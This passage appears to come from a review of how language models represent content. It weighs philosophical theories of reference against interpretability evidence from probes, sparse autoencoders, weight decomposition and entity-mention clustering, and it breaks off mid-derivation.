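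Even a model with no fine-tuning may represent more than text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's training objective that it does nothing but predict tokens. Their best counterexample is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations, and when researchers edited those activations to flip a square, the network's next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. The state of the board was useful for predicting the next token, so training favoured preserving it. Othello is an unusually favourable case, however, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas English text does not determine the facts about coconuts in any similar way. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence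 that the network tracks the board through many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent procedure.

On a teleosemantic account, any part of an activation can be a vehicle of content if training kept that part for the information it carries. This is hard to establish because training rewards the output of the whole network and adjusts a huge number of weights at once. A researcher who finds a direction for Warsaw still has to show that training preserved that direction itself, rather than just a larger structure that contains it.

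### Reference inherited from a community

Names seem to need much less than this. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes a student called Luke who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, according to which Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Gödel proved this. When Luke texts a friend "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he says something false about Peano. His only substantive belief fits Gödel, but he refers to Peano because he took the name from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern would refer to nobody.

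Mandelkern and Linzen draw on Kripke and on Hilary Putnam, who pointed out that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still mean beeches by "beech", partly because they defer to experts. If reference requires so little, a model's lack of experience with coconuts doesn't prevent it from referring to them. The model does need to belong to the community that uses the word, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it does. The usual objection is that Kripke required someone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, and it isn't clear that a model intends anything. Among the replies that Millière and Buckner survey, Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since it reproduces existing patterns of use, while Pepp drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass reference on.

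All of this concerns the words a model produces. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself refers, and they make no claim about activations. An n-gram model chooses each word based on which words followed the previous few in its training texts. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald argue that if such a model outputs "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, because it derives from texts whose authors referred to him. But the model is little more than a table of counts, and nobody would expect to find a state about Shakespeare in it. So even if the word "Obama" in ChatGPT's output refers to Obama, that is no evidence that any of ChatGPT's activations do.

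Coelho Mollo and Millière's uranium argument suggests that an activation could inherit reference too, since they apply it to internal representations as well as outputs. The activation at "Obama" lies on the causal path from the name in the prompt to the name in the reply, but a pulse in the octopus's cable also lies on such a path, and it is only a coded form of the word. A stronger case would need evidence that the activation does the job of a name inside the network, for example that similar states recur across different mentions of the man and that later layers use them to bring together facts about him. The claim of inheritance would then be about a state that has its own role in the network beyond transmitting the word.

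Models also seem to introduce new names, for instance for parts of a picture they have just drawn in text characters. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem, because the model has no earlier use of the name to inherit. They ascribe intentions to the model if doing so best explains its behaviour. Pepp suggests a more basic capacity to have a particular object in mind. That would require something inside the model to pick out the object, so new names might be a better place to look for internal reference than familiar ones.

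Community accounts also limit what interpretability could find. In Putnam's example, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. Before anyone knew the chemistry, people on Earth used "water" for H₂O and people on Twin Earth used it for XYZ. Suppose people on each planet trained a network on the same sentences from the same starting weights. The two networks would have identical activations. If their states inherit reference, one network's "water" state is about H₂O and the other's is about XYZ, and no probe or intervention could detect the difference. Researchers could still identify which part of the network is the vehicle, but they would have to look at the history of the training text to learn what it refers to. On this account, the vehicle could be any size.

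### Structural correspondence, and why it is cheap

Structural accounts take maps as their model. An internal structure corresponds to an outside one if there is a way of pairing states with things, f, that preserves a relation:

a R b exactly when f(a) S f(b)

For example, R might be "lies further along this direction than", and S might be "is north of". Williams's example from biology is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell is most active in one location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan, the brain uses these links between cells to find a short route while the rat is standing still. The relation between the cells needn't be spatial, as long as it follows the same pattern.

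This looks like an answer to the octopus, because a network could acquire a structure that matches the world without ever touching it. Williams objects that such correspondences are far too easy to find. For example, we can pair any five activations with five cities at random and define R to hold between two activations whenever the first one's city is north of the second one's. The activations then correspond to the cities by construction. Real studies don't define their relations this way, but a milder version of the problem affects them. A linear probe that reads several thousand numbers can usually fit any list of latitudes for a few hundred cities, even a shuffled list, so researchers test probes on cities left out of the training. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports a 2026 proof by Gröger and others that the number of chance correlations between activations and outside properties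 grows as models get larger.

Williams therefore holds that a correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task. He divides this into two requirements, causal sensitivity and success relevance.

Causal sensitivity requires later processing to respond to the internal relation. If the shades of neurons happened to mirror something in the world, they would fail this test, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. In a language model, the correspondence consists of relations *between* activations, so it isn't enough to show that changing one activation changes the output. Williams finds suggestive evidence in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who gave models a worked example about the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers the network added a particular vector,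 which changed its provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to other prompts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that a network might work out the offset from France to Paris and apply it to Poland, in which case the relation between the vectors would itself affect the output.

Success relevance requires the external side of the correspondence to help explain the system's success. Distances between states in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to those internal distances, the asteroids don't explain how it catches flies. Applying this requirement means knowing the system's task, which Williams, like Shea, identifies from its training history. His account is therefore a hybrid, and a purely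 pre-trained model is the hard case for it. Such a model's task is to predict text, but it might represent real geography as a step towards doing so. For instance, to continue a passage in the voice of someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the actual capitals and then introduce errors. Or it might go straight from one set of words to another, without representing the geography.

### Colours, places and dates

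Researchers have reported correspondences of this kind for several years. In 2021, Abdou and others compared activations for colour terms in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with CIELAB, a three-dimensional system that places similar-looking colours close together. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on activations from Llama-2 and Pythia to predict the approximate locations of places and dates of events. Along some directions, an event's activation fell between those of earlier and later events.

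Williams lists two explanations that compete with the claim that these models represent colours, places and times. The match between the activations and the world could be a coincidence. Or the activations could correspond to some other structure that resembles the world, and that structure could explain the model's success. The obvious candidate is word statistics. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that partly reflect how the colours look, so a network that had learned only those patterns would match the CIELAB colour space as a side effect.

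Recent evidence makes this second rival explanation hard to dismiss for places and dates. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the probing with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it and do no further processing. On Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, these embeddings predict both the coordinates of places and the years in which historical figures died. Language models do better, but where the researchers could examine the advantage, it came mostly from getting the country or century right, not from the finer ordering within them that a map or timeline would add. This is what one would expect if the information came from words, since the vocabulary around a French town is good evidence that it is in France but poor evidence of whether it is north of the next one. Much of the remaining advantage came from identifying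 which entity a name stands for. Static vectors for Wikipedia entities, with ambiguous names already sorted out, matched Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on years of death.

These results undermine the inference from decoding to a map of the world, but they don't show that the models lack such a map, because they leave open which structure the models *use*. Williams proposes testing this where the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, Australia is probably mentioned more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. A researcher could adjust the activations to fit first the facts and then the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves performance more. Improvement would mean better text prediction for a purely pre-trained model and more accurate answers for a fine-tuned one.

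The closest Williams found to this is a 2023 study of DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo by Chen and others. They trained probes for latitude and longitude, then pushed each city's activation towards or away from the values for its true position. Pushing it away made the models much worse at completing sentences about which country the city is in, while pushing it closer helped only slightly. Williams points out that both models had only been pre-trained, so truth was the wrong measure of their success. That matters little here, as the true country is nearly always the most likely next word too. His more damaging criticism is that Chen and others never altered how well the activations fit word statistics, for comparison. A push that moves Tokyo's activation away from the values for its coordinates may also move it away from the words that go with Japan.

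Two papers give mixed evidence on whether models use what probes can find. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) studies temporal horizon, roughly whether a text concerns the short or the long term. It finds that this property lies along a direction that affects the output, most clearly in the layers where the network is still building the representation. But the attention heads that encode the property best are almost entirely different from those that use it, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which components use the property. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in widely used languages, models whose activations lay out dates more nearly in a straight line are also better at date arithmetic and similar tasks. Success relevance requires a link between the quality of the correspondence and success, but this link is only a correlation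 across models, and a generally better model might have both the straighter layout and the better performance.

The clearest interventions involve spatial situations described in a prompt. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced middle-layer activations with ones from a different spatial situation, the models' answers shifted towards that situation. Removing the most important spatial latents of a sparse autoencoder cut accuracy by 29% on questions about orientation and by 14.5% on following spatial instructions, while removing unrelated latents had almost no effect. This is good evidence that models use spatial information. But the positions come from the prompt, as in Othello, so these results don't show whether a state for Tokyo is about the city.

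### What a structure requires of its vehicles

Structural accounts place the strictest requirements on which level of a network can have content. They make content depend on relations, so no neuron, direction or activation could represent Tokyo if it were the only one of its kind. A relation between things in the world doesn't by itself determine whether content belongs to whole activations or their parts, because a network can also represent a relation with a single part. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, trains probes on sentences such as "the watch is to the right of the radio" and looks for one direction for each of *above*, *below*, *left* and *right*.

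The results on places fit either an informational or a structural account. If later layers read how far Tokyo's activation extends along a latitude direction, that direction carries the information and an informational account is enough. A structural account explains more if the network compares the activations of two cities, as it might when asked whether Oslo is north of Rome. Chen and others used prompts that named one city at a time, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

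The choice of account also affects whom a state refers to. Suppose a model has learned the same falsehood as Luke, and its state for "Peano" is where a state for the man who proved incompleteness should be. A structural account would naturally pair that state with Gödel, unless something besides the structure fixes the pairing. A community account would pair it with Peano and count the falsehood as a mistake about him. Kripke's cases support the community account for people's words, but no experiment on activations has yet shown that a model's internal states likewise refer to the person who bears the name.

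## Dividing an activation into parts: neurons, directions, regions, dictionary latents and weight components

Anyone who claims that part of an activation refers to Obama has to specify the part. Nothing in the activation's list of numbers marks where one part ends and the next begins. Researchers have tried dividing activations into neurons, directions, larger subspaces and the latents of sparse autoencoders. Others divide the space of possible activations into regions, or the weights that act on activations into components. All of these methods produce parts that look meaningful, but the parts often differ from one method to another.

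### Neurons

Neuroscientists treated the single neuron as the unit of the brain for about a century, with successes such as the discovery of fly-detecting cells in the frog's eye. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) explains why this approach works less well for artificial networks. Researchers collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common, but often they find nothing. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and metal poles. One in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI language model, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

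Other neurons have a clear role, at least in small models. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Gurnee and others that found single neurons that detect French text. Removing such a neuron raised prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The study also found neurons in early layers that each responded to many unrelated word sequences, although the sum of three of them picked out one compound word almost perfectly. A weighted sum of neurons is a direction, so in this case the direction is a better candidate for the vehicle than any of the three neurons.

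A rotation can produce polysemantic neurons without any superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and each represents one property. If we rotate the directions that represent the properties by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both properties, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Each property can still be read along its own direction, though not from either neuron alone.

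### Directions and interference

The usual model of how directions make up an activation is a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Each f is the value of one feature, meaning a property of the input, and is zero when the property is absent. The corresponding w is the direction that represents that feature. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the activations of real models approximately have this form, with properties such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". If the hypothesis is true, the parts of an activation are the terms of the sum.

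Reading a term back is harder than writing it, because the directions may overlap. Take two directions of length 1, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the first feature is absent and the second is present, so f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1. The activation is then h = (0.6, 0.8), and the reading along w₁ is

w₁·h = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

even though the first feature is absent. In general, the reading is f₁ + 0.6f₂, so a value of 0.6 could also mean that the first feature is present at 60% strength and the second is absent. This is interference.

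If both features are always either 0 or 1, the only possible readings are 0, 0.6, 1 and 1.6, so a cutoff at 0.8 always gives the right answer despite the overlap. Alternatively, reading along (1, −0.75) gives 1 for w₁ and exactly 0 for w₂, so the best direction for *reading* a feature need not be the direction that *writes* it. A probe estimates the reading direction, while a researcher who wants to add the feature to an activation needs the writing direction, so "the direction for French" could mean either. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of reading directions can cancel all the overlaps, and the network has to use something nonlinear, such as a cutoff.

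A nonlinear step can make a large difference. Shi and colleagues work through a case with two features and a single dimension. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second, except when both are present and cancel out. That happens with probability p², and the share of each feature's variance that this decoder explains is

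R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

If each feature is present in one input in a hundred, this is about 99%. The best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, because the other feature contributes as much variation to h. A poor score from a linear regression therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing. A classifier with a cutoff at 0.5 would do almost as well as the ReLU, since the cutoff is a nonlinear step. The example is also awkward for the view that directions are the basic units, because this one line carries two unrelated features, one on each side of zero.

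*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that transformers store information along directions, despite their many nonlinear steps, because some of their components read activations linearly. One example is the final step, which turns an activation into scores for each possible next token. A linear component computes w·h, where h is the activation and w is a vector of weights, so any part of h perpendicular to w has no effect on the result. For such a component to detect France in every context, the relevant information must always lie along w, whether the text mentions "France" or "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Saurez, Lee and Har checked this in Llama 3 8B by comparing the activation for each country's name with those for indirect descriptions. In 91.5% of attention heads, the name matched descriptions of its own country better than descriptions of the others.

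They also trained a small transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, with a nonlinear final step instead of the usual linear one. It reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. So a network can do without linear structure if whatever reads the activations is nonlinear. This limits the theorem, which assumes that some linear reader can recover the feature in every context. Much of a transformer's computation happens in MLPs, which are nonlinear, and a feature that only MLPs use could take another form. The match between "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" also doesn't establish whether the shared direction stands for the country or for properties that French things have in common.

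### Circles and other curved sets

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two claims within the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that activations are sparse sums of representations, with only a few active at once, and the second is that each representation lies along a single line. They dispute the second. Their best examples are the days of the week and the months, which lie in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

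Arranging the days of the week in a circle takes two dimensions. If Monday is at angle zero and each day is a seventh of a turn after the last, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62. The vertical coordinates are all different, but Monday's falls between Thursday's and Friday's, so neither coordinate alone keeps the days in order. The circle is useful for arithmetic because adding two days means turning by two sevenths of a circle.

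Only some pairs of dimensions form a genuine unit, and Engels and colleagues define which. They call a feature reducible, and so not a unit, if after some rotation and shift it separates into two parts that vary independently, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first, and breeds of dog of the second. The weekday circle scores well for irreducibility on approximate versions of both tests. The researchers found it by grouping SAE latents with similar directions, then looking at what each group reconstructed.

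Shi and colleagues assess how strong the evidence is. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of the activation in the circle's plane had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer, which is good evidence that the plane carries the information these models use. GPT-2 also has clean circles, but it gets only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, and nobody has tested its circles by intervention. Prieto and others showed in 2026 that squeezing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a small layer can also produce a circle, so models might represent the months with twelve one-dimensional features.

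Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in a weaker sense, because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. The part is now a plane that represents the day of the week, and Tuesday is a position within it. This fits a structural account of content well, since the position means Tuesday partly because of where the other days are.

Curved sets also affect what an SAE finds. In a 2026 study of Llama 3.1 8B that Shi and colleagues review, Bhalla and others found that SAEs covered such sets with many latents, each responding to one part of the set. To cover calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for particular final digits and others for particular decades. A researcher who looked at only one of these latents might report a feature for the 1980s and miss the curve it belongs to.

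### Regions of activation space

In the example with two features in one dimension, the positive half of the line carried one feature and the negative half carried the other. Black and colleagues generalise this by treating regions as the units.

Part of their argument is that an activation's content can change when its length changes but its direction doesn't. When they scaled up the activation for a picture of a cougar, the classifier changed its answer to "cheetah", because the longer activation pushed some later neurons past the thresholds at which they switch on. If direction determined content, scaling should only have made the content more intense.

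Each ReLU neuron divides its layer's input space into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Together, many neurons divide the space into regions called polytopes, each with a binary code that records which neurons are on. No neuron switches on or off within a polytope, so the network only multiplies and adds there, and directions have stable effects. Black and colleagues report that groups of neighbouring polytopes can have a single meaning even where a direction passing through them has several meanings, and that polytope boundaries cluster where the meaning changes.

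This description is exact for ReLU networks but only approximate for the smoother functions in most language models. It is also unwieldy, since the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. And it places each whole activation in exactly one polytope rather than dividing it into parts. If an activation carries ten independent yes-or-no properties, there could be 1,024 combinations to tell apart, whereas ten directions would be enough. One could use larger regions with a single boundary each, but each boundary belongs to one neuron, which brings back the original problem. Regions are more useful for identifying where a direction can be trusted than for replacing directions.

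### Sparse autoencoders

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function such as the ReLU that sets most entries of z to zero. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

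The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises total activity among the latents. A larger λ makes the reconstruction use fewer latents but also makes it less accurate. TopK, another common SAE design, omits the second term and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

Every latent therefore has two vectors. Its row of W_enc determines when it fires, and its column of W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. People usually label a latent by looking at when it fires, but steering adds its decoder direction, so the label may not describe the effect of steering.

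Shi and colleagues mention an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million ever fired. Researchers chose the number of latents, so it doesn't measure how many things the models represent. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so up to 35% of the variance may have no corresponding latent.

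### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE trained on the same activations often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for words beginning with a small "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L".

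Splitting may or may not reveal finer distinctions that the model makes. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and others on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two. So the SAE's objective can favour splitting even when there are no finer distinctions to find.

Absorption is more misleading, because a latent that seems to have a clear meaning fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE for Gemma 2 2B in which latent 6510 seemed to detect words beginning with "S". Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", while latent 1085 fired on "short" and its variants. The decoder direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for initial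 "S", about a fifth of latent 6510's, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

They then tested which latent the model's answer depended on when naming the first letter of "short". Switching off latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for "S", while no other latent had much effect. After they removed the "S" component from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had this effect. The model had the information about the letter, but the SAE had moved it to a different latent.

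The sparsity penalty explains why the "begins with S" latent can stay silent on the word "short". Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂, and both features have strength 1, so the activation for "short" is w₁ + w₂. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both to fire at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent instead points halfway between w₁ and w₂, it can reconstruct the activation equally well on its own by firing at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Combining the two directions loses no information because "short" always begins with S. This doesn't require superposition, since w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular.

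Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation with artificial data. When four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the more general one. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, now includes a measure of absorption based on words where a probe detects the first letter but the letter's main latents don't fully account for it. Some newer designs greatly reduce absorption. According to Shi and colleagues, one that trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones cut the absorption rate for first letters from 0.49 to 0.05 in Gemma 2 2B. But its designers imposed that nesting, so the improvement doesn't show that the model organises its own representations the same way.

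### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs found the model's own units, changing the seed should have little effect on which latents they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched up their latents one to one. They counted a latent as shared if both its encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. In SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% were. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others.

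Many of the unshared latents had sensible interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when it would fire. So even an interpretable latent may not appear in a second training run.

Other SAEs are more consistent. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of the 3,072 latents in a GPT-2 SAE, though they compared only the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger SAEs agree less and that SAEs trained with the penalty in the loss above agree more than TopK ones, so the rate of agreement depends on the kind of SAE and its size.

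In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings, such as fragments of words, for 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones.

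Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the unstable latents are different sets of axes for the same subspace, like differently angled grids on the same floor. They found that the subspace was similar from seed to seed. But its effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's, which is too large for it to replace the individual latents as a small, well-defined unit.

### Whether there is a right dictionary

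Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Others improved it by adding information the smaller SAE had missed. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in an SAE half its size.

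Larger SAEs do worse on atomicity, even if a large enough one would be complete. Suppose a model has six features, three for colours and three for shapes. An SAE with six latents could have one for each feature, and two would be active for each coloured shape. An SAE with nine could have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and only one would be active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE, although each of its latents combines two of the model's features.

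Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 units. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital "E". A latent for rugby included units for sport, Ireland and words beginning with "R". GPT-4o mini matched a breakdown to the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

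The Einstein example suggests that a latent for a person may be a bundle of properties, some about the man and some about the spelling of his name. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists could be in the remainder. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity penalty, so its units are no more certain to be atomic than the ones it decomposes. It analyses only the SAE's weights, and as Shi and colleagues point out, Leask and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-2 itself uses these components. Leask and colleagues' results are strong evidence against treating the latents of any one SAE as canonical, but the model may still have canonical units that another method could find.

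### Components of the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, take apart the weights instead of the activations. Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, so that its effect on an activation is approximately

Wh ≈ U₁(V₁·h) + U₂(V₂·h) + …

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads how far the activation extends along one direction, V, and writes the result along another, U. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can allow for superposition.

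The method trains subcomponents that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed at each token. A second network estimates which ones are needed. The method then removes the others, wholly or partly, in many combinations, including those chosen to change the model's output as much as possible. If the estimate is right, the output should stay the same.

They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 at each token. In one attention layer, one subcomponent responds to the word "it", another to words about time and place such as "December" and "South", and a third to the openings of scientific papers.

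The method also seems to avoid splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). With transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation, the number in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The removal tests explain the difference, because if the method split one mechanism into ten narrow copies, it could mark nine as unnecessary, but some tests would leave those nine switched on. The copies' combined effect would then be too large and would change the output.

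However, the decomposition is far from exact. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71, which rises to 2.94 when only the subcomponents marked as needed are kept. The original model reached that loss about 12% of the way through training. A long enough search can also find combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose removal changes the output drastically. In some of the decompositions, a subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when V·h was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative, which is the same problem as two features sharing one dimension.

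A subcomponent also differs in kind from a part of an activation. The weights are the same for every prompt, so by Harding's argument they can't carry information about the current prompt. The quantity V·h, which the subcomponent reads, does vary with the prompt and is the better candidate for the vehicle. Weight decomposition is therefore useful evidence about which directions the network uses, whereas an ordinary SAE learns only to rebuild activations and may include directions that later layers ignore.

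### What becomes of "the feature for X"

An SAE may have more than one latent for X, although the phrase "the feature for X" implies exactly one. In the SAE for Gemma, the main latent for words beginning with "S" failed to fire on some of those words, and at least one other latent fired in its place. A larger SAE might split the main latent, and one trained with a different seed might not contain it. But Gemma's activations carry information about the first letter of "short", and the model uses that information, whichever SAE a researcher trains.

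A claim about a latent should name the SAE it comes from. "Latent 6510 in this SAE fires on most words beginning with S" is accurate, while "the model's feature for initial S" claims more than the evidence supports. When the latent doesn't fire on a word beginning with S, the model may still have detected the letter. Finding the same latent with many seeds helps rule out an accident of training, but it can't rule out an effect of the sparsity penalty, which biases every run in the same way.

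The same caution applies to latents for people. Every mention of Obama is a mention of a president, just as every instance of "short" begins with "S". An SAE could therefore reduce its sparsity penalty by including *president* in a latent that fires only on Obama and leaving its general latent for presidents inactive when he is mentioned. The resulting latent would seem to represent only Obama, but adding its direction to another activation would also add the property of being a president.

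## Where a named entity is represented: clusters, whole vectors and single neurons

Researchers have also looked for representations of named people, places and organisations without relying on an SAE's dictionary, in units ranging from groups of activations to single neurons. Names are useful for testing reference because they don't correspond one-to-one with things. "Georgia" names both a country and an American state, while "Rangoon" and "Yangon" name the same city. If a network's internal state represents the thing rather than the word, it should differ between the two Georgias and stay much the same for Rangoon and Yangon.

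### Clusters of mentions

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested both halves of this prediction in five models: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used about 164,500 sentences that mention 7,877 entities, with a label for which entity each name stands for, and recorded the activation at the last token of the name. (They gave the model each sentence twice and used the second occurrence. Otherwise a model that reads from left to right would miss any clues that come after the name.)

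They then averaged all the activations for each entity to get its centroid, and assigned every activation to the nearest centroid. Suppose there are ten mentions of Joe Biden, and eight of them lie nearest to Biden's centroid, along with four mentions of Obama. Purity is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity, here 8/12 or 0.67. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that end up in its own cluster, here 8/10 or 0.8. The F1 score combines the two:

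F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

This gives 0.73 for Biden. Low purity means a cluster mixes several entities, and low inverse purity means the mentions of one entity are scattered across clusters.

The first test used ambiguous names such as "Oxford", which in the dataset stands for the city 26 times, the university 13 times, and a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency six times each. Sakata and colleagues plotted F1 against how ambiguous the names were and reported the area under the curve, so their scores average over easy and hard names and are not percentages of correct answers. Each model scored between 0.8 and 0.9 at its best layer.

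The second test used entities with several names, such as the Māori All Blacks, a New Zealand rugby team that also appears as "NZ Maori". The best layers scored from 0.66 to a little over 0.8. GPT-2's 0.66 was only slightly above the 0.61 scored by FastText, a set of static word embeddings. Many variant names share words or spelling, so a method can group them without any information about the team. Names with little in common were harder even for larger models. Llama-2 7B, for example, had an F1 score of only 0.5 for the basketball club Saski Baskonia, which also went by "Taugrés".

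The scores depend heavily on the layer. At layer 0 an activation is just the vector the model looks up for the token, so the two Georgias are indistinguishable. On ambiguous names, Llama-2 7B rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8, and had already reached 0.81 after the first layer. On variant names it rose from 0.29 to 0.82, but took three layers to get close to that. This difference makes sense, because a nearby word such as "Atlanta" is enough to separate the two Georgias, whereas matching "Taugrés" to Saski Baskonia takes stored knowledge. By the last layer, the score was still 0.88 for ambiguous names but had fallen to 0.64 for variant names. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word starts to interfere.

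### Twenty dimensions, and why random vectors score well

These scores come from reduced versions of the activations. Sakata and colleagues cut each Llama-2 7B activation from 4,096 numbers to 20 using linear discriminant analysis, a method that finds the directions along which labelled groups differ most. This lowered the F1 score over the whole dataset only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.91.

They reduced the activations because replacing them with random vectors of 4,096 entries, a different one for each mention, gave an F1 score of 0.99, which is better than any of the language models. Random vectors with 20 entries gave a score of 0.01.

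Random vectors can do so well because each mention helps to determine its own centroid. If an entity has n mentions, each one makes up 1/n of the average and pulls the centroid slightly towards itself. For random vectors with d independent entries of variance 1, the average squared distances from a mention are:

to its own entity's centroid: d(1 − 1/n)

to another entity's centroid: d(1 + 1/n)

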